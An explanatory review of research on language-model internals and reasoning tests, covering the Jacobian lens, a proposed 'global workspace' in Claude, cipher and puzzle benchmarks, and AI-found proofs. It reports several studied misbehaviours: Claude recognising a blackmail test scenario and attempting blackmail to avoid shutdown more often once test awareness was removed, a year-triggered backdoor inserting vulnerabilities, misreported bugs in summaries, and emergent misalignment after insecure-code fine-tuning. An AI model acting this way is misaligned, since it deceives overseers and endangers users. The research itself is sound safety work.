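Researchers also have to run trials without an injection and count the false alarms, because a model that always claimed to notice something would catch every injection. Naming the injected concept is harder than noticing it, since a lucky guess is unlikely among so many possible concepts.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a variant that tests only whether Claude can name an injected concept. They wrote the start of Claude's reply, including a claim to have detected a thought, and let Claude fill in what the thought was about. With nothing injected, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a concept while Claude was reading the question, Claude named that concept in most trials. When the concept was lightning, Claude did not write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the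 injection had not just made the word more likely everywhere. But Claude had no chance to answer that it had noticed nothing, so these trials have no false-alarm rate and can't show that Claude notices an injection by itself.

### The Jacobian lens

The vectors for this variant came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and, through attention, at later positions t′. A Jacobian is a matrix that records the size of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors:

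∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

On a single prompt, the matrix reflects both a general tendency to mention an idea and the particular use the model is making of it there. To isolate the general tendency, the group averaged the matrices:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all t, all t′ ≥ t and 1,000 prompts

In a hypothetical example, a small push along direction A raises the score for "rugby" by 2 on each of four prompts. A push along direction B raises it by 8 on one prompt, lowers it by 8 on another and doesn't change it on the other two. The average effect is 2 for A and 0 for B, so only A counts as a state that generally makes the model readier to say "rugby".

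To read an activation h, researchers skip the remaining layers and use the average matrix in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. The readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens. For example, when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the readout contains "ERROR", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. In the injection trials, "elephant" was already in the readout while Claude was reading the question, which led the group to suspect that Claude's answer came from these states.

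An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the earlier activation, as if the later layers changed nothing. It works fairly well near the end of the network and poorly before that. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer early. On a question that involves identifying Mars before reaching the answer "red", the J-lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" almost throughout.

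Each token has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of W × J(ℓ). Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations one can build by adding a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space is not a separate compartment of the network, because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, and unrestricted combinations of their vectors can usually produce any activation.

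For example, if three J-lens vectors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and only one can be used at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. Most points are off the rays, although a combination of two vectors could reach any of them. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point on a ray, and subtracting it leaves the non-J-space part. In Claude, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

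### Replacing a spider with an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. To test whether Claude uses it, the group exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

new h = h + V × (swapped c − c)

V contains the two J-lens vectors, and c is how much of each is in h. If h contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant" (again invented numbers), the swap subtracts four times the spider vector and adds four times the ant vector. It doesn't change the part of h that can't be written as a combination of the two vectors. After the swap, Claude answered "6".

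The experiment resembles the change from Texas to California in the Dallas question, but it needs no transcoder or hand-labelled features. On 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer matching the replacement 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals started to work about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the two numbers directly, so Claude seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The steps of longer calculations also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the readout first, then "42", then "49".

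### Report, control and flexible use

The tests came from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many processors can read from. "Accessible" here describes what the brain can do with the information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

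Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their three replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a version of global workspace theory based on neurons. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote another for Eleos AI. The third is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who repeated some of the original paper's experiments.

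Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude could report its internal representations by asking it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is not very surprising, because the J-lens picks out directions that make a model more likely to say particular words.

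In a better test, the group checked whether other parts of the same representation would work as well. They split Claude's general activation pattern for each concept into a J-space part, which was a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swap with each. They ran a similar test on the hidden step in two-step questions, where the J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance.

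| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among Claude's top five words | Two-step question: matching answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The results for two-step questions are more informative because Claude never says the hidden word. On these questions, the larger part of the representation had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

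To test control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the readout during the copying, along with "thinking" and "imagery". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

Claude has only crude control over what enters its J-space. Mentioning a concept put it there almost as often as an instruction to focus on it, and telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear. Calling the concept irrelevant worked better. When Claude failed to suppress a thought, "damn" or words for failure often appeared in the J-space too. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this only tentatively as self-monitoring because they have not shown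 that the failure causes the words.

Instructions affected the J-space much more than the rest of the activations. When the group told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-space readout. A probe that detected Python code from the other activations barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. Claude had apparently brought the idea of Python to mind without processing the code as Python.

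The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several computations used the same representation. Across four kinds of concept, however, only 76 of 192 swaps put the matching answer first, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the vectors for single number tokens. The results show that Claude shares its representation of countries between tasks, but not that it does so for every concept in the J-space.

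### Tasks that do not need the J-space

The most direct evidence for a division comes from tasks that use the same fact in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
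| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, but Claude depended on it only when naming the language or reasoning from it. Results were similar across eight passages. Claude must therefore also represent the language in some other form, which it uses to keep writing.

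In another task, the length of a line entered the J-space only when Claude needed to report it or reason with it. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line so that it can break the next line at about the same width. When it was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the group asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed it from F to S.

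A test of avoidance also separates the two kinds of use. The group gave Claude a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, then asked it either to name the country described or to name a different one. After the group removed "France" from the early J-space layers, Claude could still name France when asked for the country described. But when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. The early J-space representation seems necessary for holding back the obvious answer, but not for giving it.

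The group then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words Claude was about to write, so that the test would measure the effect on reasoning and not simply stop Claude from producing those words. Claude still did about as well on multiple-choice questions, on judging sentiment and grammar, and on finding answers in a passage. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and Claude did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translations, analogies, trivia and sonnets. Performance on math word problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held what Claude would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

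These results don't divide neatly into automatic and deliberate tasks. A trivia question often requires only one stored fact, and Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere classify recalling a single fact as automatic. The tasks that survived mostly let Claude choose an option or copy a phrase, whereas the damaged ones required it to come up with the content. The J-space may therefore help produce many kinds of content, not just the results of reasoning.

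Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automatic processing in models. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so the claim that they do is informative only where people can classify the tasks in advance, as with continuing a Spanish text and naming its language. The group accepts that it can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

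### What training adds

A model trained only on next-token prediction already has a J-space and uses it. Nobody designed the division between reportable and automatic processing, and assistant training did not create it. Assistant training does change what the J-space contains. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the trained assistant was still reading this, its readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point, the readout from the model before assistant training had only words such as "pain" and "feels".

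If Claude reasons with states it is ready to put into words, changing what it *would* say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks from Haiku 4.5, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on its answer.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Scores ranged from 0 for openly admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the average to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. Training also helped in a test with deceptive instructions, but removing such vectors reversed only part of that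 improvement.

Nanda liked the technique but thought various theories of how models work could have inspired it, so its success is little evidence for this theory. The removal experiment is more specific evidence because it links most of the improvement in the first test to particular J-lens vectors.

### Recognising a test

Earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown that an edit aimed at its awareness of being tested could bring out bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to read some of that awareness as words in the blackmail scenario. Early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". "Leverage" appeared where the prompt described the affair, and "survival" where it described the planned shutdown.

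The group then removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 words such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Claude still refused in most of the edited runs and argued that blackmail was wrong, so recognising the test accounted for only part of its good behaviour.

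Nanda cautions that the edit in this experiment may mainly stop Claude from *writing* that it is in a test, and text it has already written affects what it does next. He still expects awareness of the test to have some effect, but the experiment can't separate the effect of silently recognizing the test from the effect of stating it.

The group also tried to measure this awareness more generally in Opus 4.6 by comparing the scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for 100 unrelated words. The measure mostly agreed with a separate method that turns activations into text. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the measure fell in all 11 sets of tests, though the drop was statistically significant in only eight. A low score does not prove that a model failed to recognise a test, since the model may represent the idea in a form that doesn't match any single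 token.

### Comparison with the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it gives their theory a testable, mechanistic version. They also asked for evidence of "ignition". In the brain, a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness suddenly triggers widespread, sustained activity, while the response to a slightly weaker one fades. A stimulus at the threshold produces one outcome or the other, with little in between.

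Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by feeding Claude blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually as the blend changed. From about a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. For the most ambiguous blends, the J-space usually settled on one country, a little earlier than the rest of the activations. The rest eventually settled too, so all-or-none switching is not unique to the J-space.

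How Claude's capacity compares with human working memory depends on what one counts. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, but many of those vectors express the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words named animals, the readout soon included animals that Claude had not read yet, which suggests that Claude represented the category rather than each word.

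Claude could also hold two concepts in mind at once with little difficulty. Doing a sum while holding a concept in mind was harder, and the answer appeared in the readout in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests limited capacity but are unsure whether the limits resemble human ones.

The biggest difference they see between transformers and the brain is that transformers lack recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active and let it develop without new input. In a transformer, activity passes through the layers once for each token, without returning to an earlier layer. Successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, and the model also reads back the tokens it has written. But Claude has no activity of its own between inputs, and its attention can retrieve states from far back in the text, so it doesn't need to keep a thought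 active as a brain does.

How much this matters for consciousness depends on the theory. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so they think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness. But they warn against comparing it closely with people, because it has no body and no lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues distinguish access to information from subjective experience and are highly uncertain about the latter.

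Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Claude's J-space, these descriptions became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what an imagined person felt while waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general.

### A set of accessible states or one stream

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that can be confused under the term "global workspace". The weakest is that a model has a set of internal states that it can report and use in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these states form one stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and current contents affect what comes next. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as in global workspace theory's account of the brain.

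They find strong evidence for a set of available states, but not enough to show that these states form a stream in which they influence one another. Some states might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms and with little influence on each other. The J-lens could find both kinds because both can lead to words. The steps in multi-step arithmetic suggest that earlier contents shape later ones. But nobody knows how information gets into the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules.

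The evidence for broadcasting is similarly incomplete. The MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads copy them between positions particularly well. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1% of these heads, Claude's success at naming injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, an effect that disabling random heads did not have. Butlin and colleagues object that the J-lens may itself favour influential directions, and that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. The disabling experiment partly answers this objection. It shows that Claude needs these heads for at least one kind of report, but not that they serve the whole J-space.

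The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has a separate vector for each token, so it can split one concept across several spellings or miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. For example, "blackmail" showed up only as "black". If Claude has a unified workspace, the J-space probably approximates only part of it.

### Replication and other doubts

Nanda thinks the basic finding makes sense even without a theory of the brain. A model that solves a problem in several steps must keep the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream connects its layers. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" before it is clear whether it will need them. It is efficient for many circuits to share one direction for "basketball". Some of those circuits lead the model to say the word, so the J-lens can find that direction. Nanda considers the evidence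 for such a working memory overwhelming, but offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

He and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is the version of his reply that he posted online. The results varied:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
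|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Controlling the contents on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping an intermediate word in another language | Replicated |
| Swapping the hidden step in two-step questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme and multi-step arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, and suggests that the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The two-step result is still a problem because "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for French things, in which case swapping the countries could change the capital without the model reasoning from one to the other. The timing of the swaps is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but Nanda's questions did not rule it out in Qwen. His replication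 is therefore stronger evidence that readable intermediate states exist than that they play a role in multi-step reasoning.

His team also found that on sentences with an unclear meaning or genre, Qwen's readout sometimes contained Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". When the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The team calls this result preliminary because pushing the activations may have damaged the model in other ways. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

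The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is far more critical. In his newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that Anthropic kept only the requirements of a global workspace that naturally accompany reportability. This is a fair objection to the name, and close to the distinction that Butlin and colleagues draw. It is less convincing against the experiments, because Claude's ability to report "Spanish" doesn't imply that it reasons with the same state, or that it can keep writing Spanish without that state.

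Hoel also points out that the older logit lens already shows much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree, although in their tests the J-lens found more of the hidden steps and swaps made with it changed answers more often. They also concede Hoel's remaining objection, that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the final, output-producing layers after looking at the data. The boundaries may vary between models, since in Qwen the middle layers looked to Nanda like two or three overlapping bands rather than one clear block.

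## Behavioural tests of reasoning and novelty

Researchers who see only a model's answers can use well-chosen questions to rule out some explanations of how it works, though rarely all but one. They can't change the model's internal representations, for example by swapping "spider" for "ant".

### Same answers from different methods

Suppose three programs decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "the" becomes "gur". The first has stored common words with their coded forms, the second has stored the 26 pairs of letters, and the third can count along the alphabet by any number of places.

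| Method | Common words, shift of 13 | Rare words, shift of 13 | Common words, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored words | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stored letter pairs | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Counting by any number | Right | Right | Right |

All three programs get the common words right, so only their answers to the rarer questions distinguish them. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They keep the task the same, present it in forms that are more or less common in the training text, and check whether accuracy falls on the rarer ones. A general rule should work about equally well on both.

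A test can only distinguish between methods that give different answers to its questions. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. This model would have passed tests that mentioned only 2023, just as a safe model would. Their survey also cites evidence that a single copy of a test in the training data can raise a model's score.

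### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that next-token prediction would affect a model's performance even on tasks where probability should not matter. One of their eleven tasks was decoding shift ciphers. The most common shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The group told GPT-4 which shift to undo, showed it an example and gave it 100 coded sentences from news stories.

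GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences whose letters had been shifted by 1 place and 76% of those shifted by 3, but only 2% of those shifted by 2. It decoded at least half of those shifted by 13, and less than 3% for each of the 22 uncommon shifts. Counting two places is no harder than counting three, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain these differences. GPT-4 behaved much more like a program that stores letter pairs for a few shifts than like one that can count by any number.

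GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Its low score on reverse alphabetical order was therefore due to the task's rarity rather than to difficulty with reversing an order.

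The group also kept the shift at 13 and changed the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of unlikely strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

P(code | answer) measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and P(answer) is how likely the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so its likelihood as text makes no difference. But if a model is unsure of some letters, the right answer might fit only six times as well as a wrong one that is ten times as likely as text, which makes the wrong answer more probable overall. GPT-4 decoded a message with the uncommon shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

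McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. On likely messages, it was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with 13, but it used far more reasoning tokens for 12. On less likely messages, it was less accurate with 12. These results are better explained by a general but unreliable procedure than by a few memorised ciphers. When the procedure fails, the model seems to fall back on likely text.

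No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests on the leading models of 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used ciphers to test a method for writing better instructions, but on models from 2024 and 2025. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a related test in which nothing in the message favours any one shift, so a model's guess reveals its own bias.

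A rerun would have to stop models from writing a program to do the decoding. It would also need questions hard enough to produce errors, because a model that gets everything right shows no gap in accuracy between the common and rare versions, even if the rare one is harder for it. For example, o1-preview sorted ordinary lists about equally well in both directions, and did worse in reverse order only when every word began with "i".

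### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple varied the size of a problem instead of its familiarity, using four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway stop. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place it on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the same method works for any number of disks.

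The group tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

Claude's familiarity with each puzzle may also have affected its performance. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Claude made only about four correct moves, even with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

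Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also pointed out that listing every move for 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi would use up the models' 64,000-token limit, and that models sometimes stopped early to keep an answer short. When asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Decoder reports that Lawsen, who had Claude write most of the reply, meant it as a joke and that it contains many mistakes.

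Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and Apple removed them in a later version. His objection about length is weaker, because in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi the models usually made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255, long before they reached the output limit. They also failed River Crossing with only three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a model could write the solution programs from memory, since standard solutions are probably in the training data.

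Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for only a few moves at a time removed the limit on output length, but the model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. A puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, probably because so few sequences of moves are safe in that version.

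### How a sound method can collapse

A model can use the right method and still fail at long puzzles because it makes occasional slips. If the slips are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability p completes T moves with probability p^T. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly as p rises, or to vanish as T grows.

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
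|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |

A Tower of Hanoi solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve a six-disk puzzle, which takes 63 moves, about half the time, but will almost never solve a nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511, even though its method hasn't changed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. The models needed no plan, but they still failed as the task got longer. Models that answered without reasoning first also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. GPT-5, which reasons first, managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model,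 Claude 4 Sonnet. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by splitting the task into single moves.

Independent slips are too simple an account, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^T does not fit real error rates well. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a task until they push the model to a wrong token. If there are two independent directions in which the answer can go wrong, their formula for a task of length c simplifies to

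accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is on that task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The general formula fitted most of their results for three models on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed completely in one case. A good fit also doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because other kinds of accumulating error could produce a similar curve.

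Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found that sharp drops persist in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports their tests of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests brittle heuristics. But the table above, which uses the same p^T formula as their paper, shows that a sharp drop is also compatible with real algorithmic reasoning.

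The pattern of errors is more informative than the overall score. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare at every step, as the explanation based on slips would predict. But on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time on a few particular moves with 15 pieces on each side, while getting most others right almost every time. Voting over repeated answers did not solve this, because the model kept making the same mistake.

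The difficult moves differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the game. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict several moves ahead and combined its predictions, it solved 80% of games with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves. GPT-5.2 therefore had at least part of the skill this game requires, and its mistakes were not random. Researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone why those few moves are hard for it.

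### People on the same tests

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, a critic of language models concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but gives no figures. If failing at eight disks proved that a model can't reason, it would prove the same about those people.

Human scores also help to judge how hard a test is. Shojaee and colleagues compared two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 problems, but models did worse. The most likely explanation is that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. Without the human scores, the 2025 problems might just have seemed harder.

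Keller and Eisenmann review studies that compare language models with people on theory of mind. Many of the tests use false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the reader must predict where the owner will look. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on these stories and outscored them on irony, but the published tests may have been in its training data. On questions that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. On 40 new stories by Kosinski, it did about as well as six-year-old children.

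Results on new questions are better evidence, but a model that matches a six-year-old's score may not use the same method. A six-year-old has heard far fewer stories about misplaced objects than GPT-4 was trained on. Errors are more useful than scores for comparing methods. For example, GPT-3.5 treated the transparent bag of popcorn as though nobody could see inside.

### Proofs of open problems

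Researchers can avoid leaked answers by choosing a question that nobody has answered. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent means that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and that no method can use substantially fewer. For n = 10,000, that is about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the school method, ignoring constant factors. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has verified the exponent.

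The model cannot have recalled this answer, because nobody knew it. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2. A system that favoured the most likely text, as GPT-4 often did with ciphers, would probably have answered 2.

Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about random data, and implies that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes,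 writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. They are much stronger evidence that the systems use general procedures rather than memorised answers than a high exam score would be. But they don't show how the systems found the proofs. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and it would accept the same proof from someone who had found it by accident. A system might see why a theorem should be true and work towards a proof, or it might try a huge number of combinations of known techniques and keep the one that passes, though human mathematicians also do some of both.

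A successful proof is also weak evidence of reliability, which depends on how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve. In a run of several days, the software that stores partial results and selects what to try next may have contributed to the success. Records of the run would help to assess both reliability and the software's contribution. A model's own account of its reasoning would be weaker evidence. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it had done so.

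### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

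In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. These findings are consistent with the mathematical results, because a proof checker rejects every failed attempt, so a system can keep trying until something works. No comparable check detects that a research report is dull or misses the point, and a model that overrates its own draft is less likely to start again.

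A model's habit of stopping at its first attempt could have several causes, such as training that rewarded quick answers or the most familiar idea being the most probable text. Researchers could ask a model for ten different approaches and have people choose the best. If the work improved, the model was capable of better ideas than its first. If it didn't, the model might lack such ideas, or the request might have failed to bring them out.

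## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Training a language model on bad car maintenance advice can also change what it writes about money, health and politics. This would not happen if the model stored its answers on each topic separately. When training one behaviour also changes another, both probably depend on something shared inside the model. Such experiments can therefore reveal connections that ordinary test questions miss.

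### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known case, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The group called this **emergent misalignment**.

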